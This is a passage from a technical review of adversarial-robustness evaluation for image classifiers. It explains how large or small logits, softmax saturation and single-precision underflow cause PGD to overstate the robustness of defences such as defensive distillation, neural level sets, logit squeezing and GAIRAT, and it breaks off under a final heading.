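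This also explains why fairly large T does slightly worse, even before underflow begins. At those values the attack approaches PGD on the margin loss, which left 54.23% accuracy in the same ablation, compared with 53.42% at T ≈ 1. The advantage of T = 1 does not follow from exact arithmetic, and seems to be an empirical compromise between following one wrong class and following all of them.

Testing attacks on a two-class network would distinguish between the two explanations. Such a network has only one wrong class, so in exact arithmetic the direction of the gradient does not depend on T. If attacks were still weak at small T, rounding would have to be the cause. The resemblance between Yu and Xu's error curve and their accuracy curve does not show which explanation is right, because the error curve is for two classes and the accuracy curve is for ten.

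On the TRADES network in single precision, they also followed images near the decision boundary on which ordinary PGD failed but the rescaled attack succeeded. Under ordinary PGD, the correct class's lead fell almost to zero within a few steps and then stayed positive. Under the rescaled attack, it kept falling smoothly past zero. They attribute the stall to rounding errors that grow as the lead shrinks.

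Here too, rescaling should change the attack even in exact arithmetic. Suppose the attack has brought the logits to 5, 4.9 and 3. At their original scale, the third class still has 13% of the wrong-class weight and can push some pixels in the wrong direction. Fixing the margin at 1 multiplies the logits by ten, which reduces the third class's share to about 6 × 10^-9. The rescaled attack therefore concentrates on the runner-up just as it reaches the boundary. Rounding is an unlikely cause of the stall because none of the probabilities at the original scale is extremely small or close to 1.

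In another experiment, they deliberately scaled the logits so that the probabilities of all but the top few classes underflowed to zero, and found that PGD was stronger when more classes remained. They infer that each extra logit helps the attack, but the last class they keep has a probability of around 10^-45, which is far too small to influence a sign step. Keeping more classes requires a smaller multiplier, which spreads the weight more evenly among the leading wrong classes. The smaller multiplier may also bring the margin back below 16.6, where the correct class's term survives. Either effect could explain the result.

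### Margins in three published defences

Whether a defence is exposed to underflow depends on the margins it produces. Yu and Xu plotted Δ for three defences on CIFAR-10. The table also gives the accuracy they measured with 100-step PGD on the cross-entropy loss and the lowest accuracy they cite from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses much longer attacks.

| Defence | Typical Δ | PGD accuracy | Lowest cited accuracy |
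|---|---|---|---|
| Hypersphere embedding | Below 1 | 61.43% | 53.74% |
| TRADES | About 2 to 10 | 55.21% | 53.08% |
| Neural level sets | About 5,000 to 25,000 | 79.12% | 39.77% |

For neural level sets, underflow explains most of the 39-percentage-point gap. The network's clean accuracy was 81.30%, so PGD changed the outcome for only about 2% of the test images. Switching to double precision would not help, because typical margins are far above the double-precision threshold of 744. An evaluator would have to divide the logits by about 1,500 to bring a margin of 25,000 below 16.6, the threshold under which single precision still keeps the correct class's term.

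The other two networks have margins well below both single-precision thresholds, yet PGD overestimated the accuracy of one of them, hypersphere embedding, by almost eight percentage points. Yu and Xu attribute the overestimate to rounding. If the gaps among that network's wrong classes are as small as the gap between its top two classes, nearly equal weights are a more likely cause, and higher precision would again make no difference.

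### Saturation inside vision transformers

In all these cases the softmax is the last operation, so scaling down the final logits can prevent saturation without changing any decision. Vision transformers also contain softmaxes in their inner layers. They cut an image into patches and pass them through a series of attention blocks. Each block computes a score for every pair of patches, and a softmax turns each patch's scores into weights for combining information from all the patches. Rescaling the final logits does not change these scores.

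Jain and Dutta (2024), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, argue that these inner softmaxes underflow and weaken attacks. They measured the gap between the two largest scores in a normally trained ViT-B16, a standard vision transformer, on 100 ImageNet classes. In their histograms, the gaps reach roughly 40 in the first block, 200 in the sixth and 1,000 in the twelfth, so some are far above the single-precision threshold.

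They then multiplied the scores in every block by one constant and attacked an adversarially trained ViT-B16 on CIFAR-10 with 100-step PGD. Accuracy under attack fell from 61.10% to 59.43% with a multiplier of 0.01 and rose to 66.78% with a multiplier of 10. Their Adaptive Attention Scaling (AAS) attack chooses a separate multiplier for each block, using gradient steps that push the rescaled network's internal features away from the original's. It then runs an ordinary attack on the rescaled network. The table gives accuracies under 100-step PGD and GAMA, a stronger attack based on the margin loss.

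| Dataset | PGD | PGD + AAS | GAMA | GAMA + AAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 61.10% | 58.01% | 59.78% | 57.61% |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.01% | 27.02% | 28.97% | 26.08% |
| ImageNet-100 | 29.75% | 26.12% | 28.07% | 25.64% |

Running PGD for 1,000 steps did not close the gap. AAS also helped more at larger perturbation bounds. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255, it reduced accuracy under PGD from 42.96% to 35.41%.

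Underflow itself is probably not responsible. When a patch gives nearly all its attention to one other patch, the exact derivative of its attention weights is already close to zero. Gradients can still reach the pixels by other routes, such as through the values that the attention weights combine. Rounding a contribution of 10^-50 to zero makes no practical difference when it is added to the gradients from those routes. Smaller scores let more gradient through the attention weights, but they also change what the network computes.

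Rescaling attention is therefore not guaranteed to preserve the network's decisions, as rescaling the final logits is. Under AAS, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 87.43% to 87.31%, so some decisions changed. Jain and Dutta explain in their supplementary material that the attacker receives the network with its multipliers already changed and fixed. The lower accuracies were therefore measured on the modified network, which may simply be less robust than the original.

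There is some evidence that PGD overestimates the robustness of the original networks. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained transformer was 59.12% accurate under PGD, 54.24% under PGD with AAS and 53.14% under AutoAttack, which does not rescale attention. But AutoAttack also uses other losses and search methods, so its advantage over PGD may not come from saturated attention. A more direct test would be to craft adversarial images on the rescaled network and count how many also fool the original.

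## Defences that looked robust because their logits were large

Several defences looked strong when they were new because their training inflated the logits, which forced attacks to follow a gradient through a saturated function. The oldest well-known case is defensive distillation, and later proposals have repeated parts of its design.

### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, wanted to make a network's outputs less sensitive to small changes in the image. They adapted distillation, which compresses a large network by training a smaller one to reproduce its output probabilities. In their version both networks have the same size, and the temperature is high during training:

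1. Train a first network, dividing its logits by a temperature T before the softmax.
2. Run this network on the training images, still at temperature T, and record the probability it gives to each class.
3. Train a second network on these probabilities instead of the original labels, again at temperature T.
4. Deploy the second network at a temperature of 1.

They tested the result with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), a greedy method that changes a few pixel values by a large amount. The attack stops when the network picks the wrong class the attacker chose, or after 112 changes. They attacked 100 images from each dataset, targeting each of the nine wrong classes in turn. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

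| Training temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

At a temperature of 1, the second network still learns from the first one's probabilities, but the attack works about as well as it does without distillation. Almost all of the apparent protection therefore came from the temperature. At T = 20, accuracy on unaltered images was within half a percentage point of the original on both datasets.

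*On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) added a second attack, the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step of size ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. With ε = 0.3 on MNIST, the attack's success rate fell from 88.03% on an ordinary network to less than 1.5% on a network distilled at temperature T = 100.

### Why the gradients were small

Papernot and colleagues attributed the protection to small gradients. They found that the rate at which each output probability changes with each pixel contains a factor of 1/T. A high temperature should thus make the network less sensitive during training, and they expected the weights to preserve this effect after the temperature went back to 1. Their measurements seemed to support this explanation. On CIFAR-10, the mean gradient was below 10^-40 for 7,908 of the 10,000 test images at T = 100, but for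 only eight images without distillation.

The derivation holds the logits fixed, but training at temperature T makes them about T times larger, which cancels the factor of 1/T. The distilled network is therefore roughly as sensitive as an ordinary one at its training temperature. Setting the temperature back to 1 multiplies the softmax's inputs by T, so it saturates. Papernot and colleagues computed in single precision, where a mean gradient below 10^-40 is close to underflow. A gradient that small is a sign of saturation rather than a smooth classifier. They had called their explanation an intuition that needed further formal analysis.

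Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, measured the inflation on MNIST by adding up the absolute values of the ten logits for each image. The mean sum was 5.8 for the ordinary network and 482 for the network distilled at T = 100, 83 times larger. The average logit in the distilled network therefore had an absolute value of about 48. If the correct class had a logit of +48 and the others −48, the top-two margin would be 96, just under the 103 at which single precision loses the whole gradient. The sums had a standard deviation of 457 across images, so many images must have had much larger logits.

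### The corrected attacks on distillation

In the same paper, Carlini and Wagner repaired JSMA. They divided the logits by T before the softmax and took the gradient of the resulting probabilities. They also simplified the rule for choosing pixels and applied it to single pixels instead of pairs. Against the network distilled at T = 100, the repaired attack reached the chosen class for 96.4% of images, compared with 0.45% for the original attack. It changed 36 pixels on average.

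On an ordinary network the repaired attack succeeded 86% of the time. The paper points out that its changes to the attack were tuned to distilled networks, so the lower rate doesn't mean that distillation made the network weaker. The repaired attack also combined all the changes, so its 96.4% success rate on distilled networks doesn't measure the effect of dividing the logits alone. But without the division, the gradients of the probabilities would still have vanished, and the other changes would have had no usable gradients.

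A few weeks later, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, published attacks that compare the logits directly instead of using the softmax. The attacks look for the smallest change to an image that makes the target class's logit the largest. They succeeded on every image tested from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with each of three measures of the change's size, even when the target was the hardest class to reach. The table gives the average size of the change for a randomly chosen target class.

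| Size measured as | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pixels changed | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| l2 length | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Largest change to any pixel value | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value. This understates its effect on CIFAR-10 a little, since the l2 length and the largest pixel change of the adversarial perturbations both rise by about 80%. But the largest change is still 0.023, which is within the usual CIFAR-10 bound of 0.031. Raising the temperature does not seem to help either. When they trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100, the correlation between temperature and the average l2 length was −0.05.

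They also fooled the distilled network without using its gradients, by making adversarial images on an ordinary network. They required the wrong class's logit on that network to exceed all the others by a set margin. Once this margin reached 40, all the images fooled the distilled network too. A margin of about 20 was enough to fool a second ordinary network, so distillation made transfer harder but didn't prevent it.

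Carlini and Wagner found that the original version of JSMA also failed on distilled networks, which a pure scale effect does not explain. This version takes its gradients from the logits, so saturation cannot affect it. (Papernot and colleagues had used a version based on the probabilities.) Carlini and Wagner attribute the failure to the attack giving too much weight to very unlikely classes, a fault they say large logits magnify. But the attack ranks pairs of pixels by the product of two sums of logit derivatives, so multiplying all the logits by 100 multiplies every product by 10,000 and leaves the ranking unchanged. Distillation must therefore also change the logits in some other way, perhaps in the pattern among the unlikely classes, which the second network learns from the first one's probabilities.

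They also found that the fast gradient sign method still failed after they divided the logits by T, and they report that they cannot explain why. This failure is weak evidence about whether adversarial examples exist, since the method takes only one step and reached a randomly chosen target class for only 42% of images on their ordinary MNIST network. But it does show that restoring the scale of the logits does not make every attack work again.

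*Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepts that attackers can evade the original method and proposes a variant meant to address its failures.

### Dividing one network's logits by up to 1,000

Croce and Hein ran a cleaner experiment on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues (2019), changing only the scale of the logits. They divided the logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and each time ran the same PGD attack on 1,000 test images, using the cross-entropy loss, 100 steps and an l-infinity bound of 0.031. For each divisor they plotted the robust accuracy and, for correctly classified images, the share of gradient entries that were exactly zero.

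With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits was enough to give a much more accurate estimate of the network's robustness. The network, the images and the attack stayed the same, so the difference must come from the scale of the logits.

This network is the neural level sets defence, for which Yu and Xu plotted top-two margins of about 5,000 to 25,000. Dividing the logits by 10 could not be enough, because the margins would still exceed the single-precision thresholds. The values in the last column below are calculated for typical images, not measured.

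| Divisor | Typical margin after division | Expected gradient in single precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 to 25,000 | Zero |
| 10 | 500 to 2,500 | Zero |
| 100 | 50 to 250 | Zero if the original margin was above about 10,300; otherwise the correct class's term is missing |
| 1,000 | 5 to 25 | Not zero, but the correct class's term is missing if the original margin was above about 16,600 |

An evaluator who divided the logits by 10 and saw almost no change could have wrongly concluded that scale did not matter, when the divisor was too small by a factor of about 100. Even with a divisor of 1,000, PGD's gradient may still lack the term that lowers the correct class's logit for some of the images with the largest margins.

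A routine PGD run on the original logits overstates this network's robust accuracy by at least 39 percentage points, according to Yu and Xu's figures.

### Targeted attacks on saturated networks

An untargeted attack tries to raise the loss for the correct class, and saturation in the softmax removes its gradient. A targeted attack instead lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class t. The derivative of that loss with respect to the target's logit is p_t − 1. When the network gives nearly all the probability to the correct class, p_t is close to zero, so the derivative is close to −1 and the attack keeps a strong gradient.

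Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2022), in *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness*, attacked CIFAR-10 networks trained with and without distillation at T = 50. They used the basic iterative method (BIM), a form of PGD that starts from the unaltered image, with 20 steps and an l-infinity bound of 3/255. Distillation cut the success rate of the untargeted attack from 93.53% to 15.01%. It barely changed the success rate of the targeted attack, which aimed at the class of cars and succeeded on 57.36% of images without distillation and 57.22% with it.

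Carlini and Wagner had reported vanishing gradients for targeted attacks too. The disagreement probably comes from the order of the calculation. If a program computes the probabilities first, the target's probability can round to zero, and the gradient is lost before the program takes the logarithm. Computing the loss directly from the logits avoids this.

### High temperatures in the output activations

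Tuna and colleagues saw the gradient that remained for targeted attacks as a weakness in the defence and tried to remove it. Before the softmax, they passed each raw class score z through an activation function, either a sigmoid, which maps it to between 0 and 1, or a hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which maps it to between −1 and 1. During training they divided z by a temperature before applying the activation, using 20 for MNIST and 50 for CIFAR-10, and they removed it for deployment.

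Both functions flatten at their extremes, where their derivatives approach zero. Suppose that training at T = 50 pushes a score to z = 150. During training, the tanh receives 150/50 = 3, where its derivative is about 0.01. After deployment, it receives 150, where the derivative is about 2 × 10^-130. Single precision cannot represent a number that small, and it already rounds the tanh itself to exactly 1 once z is above about 9. Every path from the loss to the pixels passes through one of these derivatives, so targeted and untargeted attacks both lose their gradient.

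The table shows the success rates on CIFAR-10 at the smaller of the two tested bounds. C&W is Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack. DeepFool approximates the network as linear and steps toward the nearest class boundary.

| Attack | Ordinary | Distilled | Sigmoid | Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM, untargeted | 93.53% | 15.01% | 2.61% | 0.95% |
| BIM, targeted | 57.36% | 57.22% | 0.46% | 0.22% |
| C&W | 100% | 100% | 2.93% | 1.36% |
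| DeepFool | 99.98% | 99.76% | 2.22% | 0.87% |

The two new networks classified 82.37% and 80.15% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 83.95% for the ordinary one.

The large numbers in this defence are harder to notice than in distillation because the values that enter the softmax never exceed 1. With ten classes, the tanh network can give any class a probability of at most 0.45. Rescaling the softmax inputs would not help an attack, because the gradient is already zero at the tanh, one step earlier.

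The attacker has to change the input to the activation, by putting the training temperature back or by removing the activation altogether. Either change is as harmless to the decisions as dividing ordinary logits. The sigmoid and the tanh always increase with z and act on every class alike, so the class with the largest z also has the largest output. (In floating-point arithmetic two very large scores can both round to 1 and tie, and then the deployed network no longer separates the classes at all.)

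Tuna and colleagues ran no such attack, so there is no corrected figure to compare with those in the table. They assumed an attacker who knows the whole network but uses it "as it is". They did not run AutoAttack, or Square Attack on its own, although they describe Square Attack in their review of earlier work as able to break defences that rely on masked gradients.

Their own results give some reasons to expect a low one. The C&W attack succeeded on every image for the distilled CIFAR-10 network, whose raw scores it can read directly. It probably failed on the new networks because the attack software read the scores after the activation had flattened them. They attribute DeepFool's failure to the added non-linearity, but DeepFool also needs gradients, and zero gradients would be enough to stop it. On MNIST, the untargeted BIM attack on the tanh network succeeded on 0.19% of images at a bound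 of 0.1 and on 0.08% at 0.2, even though the larger bound permits every change the smaller one does. The difference is only about ten images, but a working attack should succeed much more often when the bound doubles, as it did on the ordinary network, where the success rate rose from 34.20% to 98.19%.

Tuna and colleagues acknowledge that their method masks gradients, and they show that, unlike distillation, it does so for targeted attacks. Their result holds for standard attacks on an unmodified copy of the network, but it is not evidence of robustness against a white-box attacker, who can edit the copy.

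### Training at a high temperature without distillation

Xuan and colleagues used a procedure close to defensive distillation, but without the first network. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with the ordinary labels at a high temperature, then evaluated it at a temperature of 1. Its accuracies jumped when the training temperature rose from 10 to 30. The first network's probabilities contributed little in the original distillation results, so one would expect this shorter procedure to inflate the logits and block attacks in much the same way.

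Both PGD and the C&W attack differentiated through this standard softmax. Xuan and colleagues chose it so that the temperature would not shrink the gradients, and they believed the attacks would then measure the network's true sensitivity. That would be right for a network with ordinary logits, but when a network has been trained at a high temperature, removing the division by the temperature saturates the softmax and shrinks the gradients.

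The pattern holds for all the networks and datasets tested. The figures in the table are for networks trained at a temperature of 100. When trained at a temperature of 1, each of these networks had 0% accuracy under PGD.

| Network and dataset | Unaltered images | PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 95.05% | 94.29% | 37.32% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 77.14% | 73.65% | 22.83% |
| ResNet-50, Tiny-ImageNet | 61.46% | 54.60% | 32.71% |
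| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 98.07% | 97.87% | 38.26% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 89.13% | 86.99% | 31.84% |

On the CIFAR-10 transformer, PGD changed the outcome for 0.2% of the test images. The C&W attack reduced accuracy to 38.26% under the same stated bound of 8/255. PGD therefore overstated robust accuracy by at least 59 percentage points, whatever the reason it failed.

The C&W figures are not reliable estimates of robustness either. For the ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 at a temperature of 1, the C&W attack left 19.19% accuracy and PGD left none, so this version of C&W misses many adversarial examples even on an undefended network. The rise to 37.32% at a training temperature of 100 might be a small gain in robustness or another effect of logit scale on an imperfect attack.

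Xuan and colleagues use measurements to support their own explanation, which is that the gradient gives PGD no clear direction. The distances from each image's features to the weight vectors of the wrong classes became more equal as the training temperature rose, at least until it was high enough to disturb training.

Even when the distances are more equal, the weights in the attack can be very unequal. Xuan and colleagues mapped the distances to a common range to compare networks, which removes their absolute size, but the softmax depends on the absolute gaps between logits. Suppose a network trained at T = 100 gives an image logits of 10, 0.1 and 0 after division by T. The two wrong classes are nearly tied, and the wrong-class weight splits 52.5% to 47.5%. The attack uses the undivided logits of 1,000, 10 and 0, which give the runner-up 99.995% of that weight. The gradient's direction is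 therefore clear in exact arithmetic, but the margin is 990, so the whole gradient is zero in single precision.

They also plotted the logits of sample images before and after PGD. For the networks trained at high temperatures, the logits were nearly identical. They note that this is unlike adversarial training, but an attack stalled by underflow would also leave the logits nearly unchanged.

Attacking each network at its own training temperature would distinguish between the two explanations, but Xuan and colleagues did not do this. Under such an attack, accuracy should stay high if equal weights protect the network and collapse if saturation protects it.

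They did not report AutoAttack results either. They discuss two of its ingredients, the DLR loss and FAB, but set both aside because each picks a wrong class to aim for, which they say makes it a targeted attack. They concede that their networks are not robust to targeted attacks and attribute the high PGD figures to a weakness of PGD. This concession undermines their main claim, because an adversarial example counts against robust accuracy however the attacker found it.

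They also report benefits that do not depend on gradients, so logit scale cannot have produced them by making an attack fail. On CIFAR-100, raising the ResNet-50's training temperature from 1 to 30 increased its accuracy from 74.58% to 78.27% on unaltered images and from 46.47% to 50.17% on images with common corruptions, such as noise and blur. The pretrained transformer showed no comparable gain.

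A preliminary experiment with adversarial training is harder to judge. The experiment applied the temperature only to the loss on unaltered images and kept it at 1 for the loss on adversarial ones, which should limit how far the logits can grow. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD rose from 42.63% at a temperature of 1 to 49.16% at 70, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 85.67% to 84.28%. A gain of this size could be real, but the experiment used only one attack, PGD at a temperature of 1, and a moderate increase in the logits could also explain it.

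## Defences that looked robust because their logits were small

Small logits can also weaken PGD without making a network more robust. At a small scale, the cross-entropy loss gives every wrong class nearly the same weight, so the gradient points in a poor direction even though it doesn't vanish. Some training methods deliberately shrink the logits by penalising their size. Others shrink them as a side effect, either because they mostly ignore images the network already classifies securely or because they use an architecture whose outputs cannot exceed 1.

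### Logit squeezing and logit pairing

In 2018, Kannan and colleagues proposed three penalties to add to the training loss. Logit squeezing penalises the length of each image's logit vector. Clean logit pairing penalises the distance between the logit vectors of two randomly paired clean training images. The two images usually belong to different classes, so their logits can be close only if neither image's correct class stands out much. Adversarial logit pairing penalises the distance between the logit vectors of an image and an adversarial version of it. This is meant to limit how much an attack changes the logits, but dividing all the logits by ten also divides that change by ten, so smaller logits reduce this penalty too.

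Squeezing can keep logits small even when the network is free to choose them. Suppose training minimises the cross-entropy loss plus λ times the squared length of the logit vector, and the network can choose an image's logits freely. With ten classes and λ = 0.5, the optimal logits are about 0.79 for the correct class and −0.09 for each wrong class. The top-two margin is then 0.88, and the correct class has a probability of only 21%. Without the penalty, training would keep widening the margin.

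In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained networks with these penalties and attacked each one on 1,000 test images. On MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 255, they allowed changes of up to 76.5. The default PGD attack took 40 steps of size 2.55. After a grid search over step sizes and step counts, they also ran 200 steps of size 50, first from one random starting point and then from 10,000, keeping the most harmful result for each image.

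| Training | Unaltered images | Default PGD | 200 larger steps | 10,000 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 98.8% | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 98.8% | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 98.9% | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The default attack's 40 steps can move a pixel by at most 102 in total, but the range this bound allows can be 153 wide, so an attack that starts near the wrong end of the range cannot reach the other end.

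On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation bound of 16/255, logit squeezing looked better than adversarial training under the default attack, with 27.0% accuracy compared with 16.0%. An attack with 400 steps, twice the default step size and 100 restarts reduced accuracy to 1.7% for logit squeezing and 6.7% for adversarial training. It also reduced the accuracy of clean logit pairing from 2.8% to 0.0%. On Tiny ImageNet, logit squeezing and clean logit pairing each had less than 1% accuracy under a targeted version of the strongest attack.

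Adversarial logit pairing held up better. On MNIST, a network trained with it, but without ordinary adversarial training, kept 88.9% accuracy under the strongest attack. The corresponding network on CIFAR-10 kept 10.7%, 3.4 percentage points more than the best network with adversarial training alone. But on Tiny ImageNet, the accuracy of a network Kannan and colleagues had released fell from 31.8% to 3.6%. Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gains are real or come from a loss that is harder to maximize.

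### Small logits or a rough loss surface

Mosbach and colleagues blame PGD's failures on the shape of the loss. They plotted the loss around individual images and found many local maxima. Every small step from such a point lowers the loss, so PGD can get stuck there before it reaches an adversarial example. They also recorded the final loss from 10,000 starting points for single MNIST images. For some images, only a few starting points led to a loss above −log(0.1). A loss above this level guarantees a wrong decision, because it means the correct class has a probability below 0.1, and with ten classes some other class must then have a higher one.

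The results for logit squeezing on MNIST support this explanation. Running PGD with more and larger steps lowered measured accuracy by 31.6 percentage points, and adding restarts lowered it by another 34.0. The network was the same throughout and its logits were never rescaled, so their small scale did not prevent PGD from removing almost all of the apparent robustness.

Scale may still contribute. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss always rises as the margin falls, so multiplying the logits by a constant cannot create or remove a local maximum. With ten classes it can, because at a small scale the loss follows the average of the wrong-class logits, which can peak at an image where no wrong class is close to winning. More restarts would help an attack avoid these peaks too.

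Rerunning the default attack with larger logits or with the margin loss, while keeping the steps and restarts the same, would separate the two causes. Mosbach and colleagues did neither. They also trained the squeezed and paired networks on images with added Gaussian noise, but reported no results for a network trained with the noise alone. We can conclude that the two penalties gave almost no real robustness, and that a rough loss surface is the better-supported explanation for why PGD missed this. We do not know how much the small logits contributed to the failure.

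### How GAIRAT shrinks margins

Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT) has no penalty on the logits. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, start from the idea that a network has limited capacity and should spend it on images close to a decision boundary. They estimate an image's distance from the boundary by κ, the number of PGD steps needed to fool the current network, up to a maximum of K. The image's adversarial version then gets the weight

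w = (1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K))) / 2

in the training loss, where λ is a constant that the developer sets. The weights are rescaled to average 1. With λ = 0, an image that the network already misclassifies has a weight close to 1 before this rescaling, and an image that survives every step has a weight of about 0.000045, some 22,000 times smaller.

Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, show how such weights affect margins in a simplified problem where training moves an image's logits directly. The margin depends only on the product of the weight and the training time, so an image with a weight 22,000 times smaller takes 22,000 times as long to reach the same margin. In real training, the weight recovers once PGD starts to succeed on the image, so one would expect many images to settle at margins just large enough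 to survive PGD.

Kanai and colleagues plotted the margins for adversarial versions of the CIFAR-10 training images, and the results fit this explanation. Ordinary adversarial training produced two groups of images, one with small margins and one with large margins. GAIRAT and three related methods each produced a single, sharp peak of margins near zero. These methods had reduced the margins of the easy images without increasing those of the hard ones.

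Small margins alone do not make a network easier to fool. Kanai and colleagues prove that an image is safe if its margin exceeds ε times the sum of two Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast the logits can change with the pixels. Dividing the logits by ten divides both sides of this condition by ten, so the same images satisfy it.

### Multiplying GAIRAT's logits by ten

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues reported that their network's best checkpoint had 57.81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD, compared with 51.96% for ordinary adversarial training. At the end of training, the figures were 53.76% and 46.73%.

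Hitaj, Pagnotta and colleagues tested this claim in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*. They retrained GAIRAT on CIFAR-10 and, only while crafting the attack, multiplied its logits by a constant α before the softmax. Of the values they tried between 0.01 and 100, α = 10 reduced GAIRAT's accuracy the most. For ordinary adversarial training and for friendly adversarial training (FAT), which trains on milder adversarial images, the attack worked best at α = 1.

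The table compares the published end-of-training accuracies with those at α = 10. PGD+ is a stronger attack with 40 steps and five random starts.

| Training | PGD, published | PGD, α = 10 | PGD+, published | PGD+, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 46.73% | 52.61% | 46.08% | 49.96% |
| FAT | 46.79% | 68.63% | 45.80% | 69.30% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% | 50.32% | 43.27% |

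GAIRAT's accuracy fell by 9.9 percentage points under PGD and 7.1 under PGD+. Hitaj and colleagues quote a drop of about 11 points in their text, from 55% to 44%, and the 55% may be their own measurement on the retrained network. Their comparison mixes published figures with new ones, so the size of the change is less certain than its direction. Their search over α confirms the direction on each network separately.

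Running PGD for more steps would not have exposed the problem. Hitaj and colleagues note that 200 steps with a very small step size barely reduced GAIRAT's accuracy.

### Why the larger logits helped

Hitaj and colleagues explain that the multiplier restores the flow of gradients to the image. They cite an experiment in which Croce and Hein rescaled the logits of the neural level sets network, and say that a larger α reduced the share of zeros in the gradient. But α divides the logits in that experiment, so the cited result shows that shrinking the logits can restore a vanished gradient. The GAIRAT attack multiplies the logits by α, which enlarges them. The mistake affects only the explanation, since the lower accuracies were measured directly.

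A better explanation is that the larger logits improve the gradient's direction. Suppose, for illustration, that an image's runner-up class has a logit 0.3 below that of the correct class, and the other eight classes have logits 0.3 lower still. These gaps are plausible for a network with margins near zero.

| α | Runner-up's share of the wrong-class weight | Rescaled margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 0.3 |
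| 10 | 72% | 3 |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 30 |

At α = 10, the attack concentrates on the runner-up class, and single precision still represents the gradient accurately. At α = 100, the margin is above 16.6, so with a standard softmax the gradient term that lowers the correct class's logit rounds to zero. This would explain why an intermediate α worked best.

The same threshold explains why α = 10 weakened the attack on ordinary adversarial training. If that defence's margins are similar to the 2 to 10 that Yu and Xu found on a TRADES network, multiplying them by ten raises them to between 20 and 100, above the threshold of 16.6.

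Rounding is a poor explanation for GAIRAT's high accuracy at α = 1. Yu and colleagues rank the logits from largest to smallest and split the gradient into terms for the gaps between neighbouring classes. The first term, which closes the gap between the top two classes, has the coefficient α(1 − p_1), where p_1 is the probability of the leading class. The second has α(1 − p_1 − p_2), and so on. When ten classes have nearly equal probabilities, the coefficients fall in even steps from about 0.9α to 0.1α. Rounding hardly affects a coefficient of 0.9α, but that coefficient is only a fifth of the sum, so the other terms can outweigh the first at many pixels.

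The evidence that GAIRAT's logits are small is indirect, because Kanai and colleagues measured margins on adversarial images, where they are smaller than on unaltered ones. MMA, a related method in their plots, also had margins near zero on adversarial images, yet Schwinn, Raab and colleagues found in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021) that a published MMA network was unusually confident on unaltered images. The best evidence that GAIRAT's logits are small is that the attack worked best with larger logits.

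The small logits may also have affected GAIRAT's training, because GAIRAT measures κ by running PGD on the cross-entropy loss at the network's own logit scale. If PGD follows a poor direction, it needs more steps, so κ rises and the image gets less weight. The lower weight then keeps the image's margin small. Nobody seems to have tested whether this feedback occurs.

### What remained of GAIRAT's robustness

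GAIRAT kept 43.27% accuracy under the strongest rescaled attack, so it did not collapse as logit squeezing did. But its gain over ordinary adversarial training disappeared. Croce and Hein measured 44.04% for the adversarially trained network by Mądry and colleagues under the full AutoAttack ensemble, which is probably a harder test than rescaled PGD. A version of GAIRAT trained with extra data kept 59% under AutoAttack, about the same as the 59.53% of an earlier network by Carmon and colleagues, which used extra data but no reweighting.

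*Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting* suggests that GAIRAT may even reduce robustness.

*Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (2023) reports that GAIRAT and another reweighting method, MAIL, did better than ordinary adversarial training under PGD but much worse under AutoAttack and the C&W attack. It suggests that both methods neglect the less vulnerable images too much. If so, GAIRAT's small margins weakened PGD and also came with a real loss of robustness on those images.

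Zhang, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that GAIRAT does not resist all attacks equally well, and argue that nobody can expect a defence trained against one attack to do so. However, the rescaled attack is still PGD with the same loss and bound, and differs from the attack used in training mainly by a constant factor.

### Hypersphere embedding

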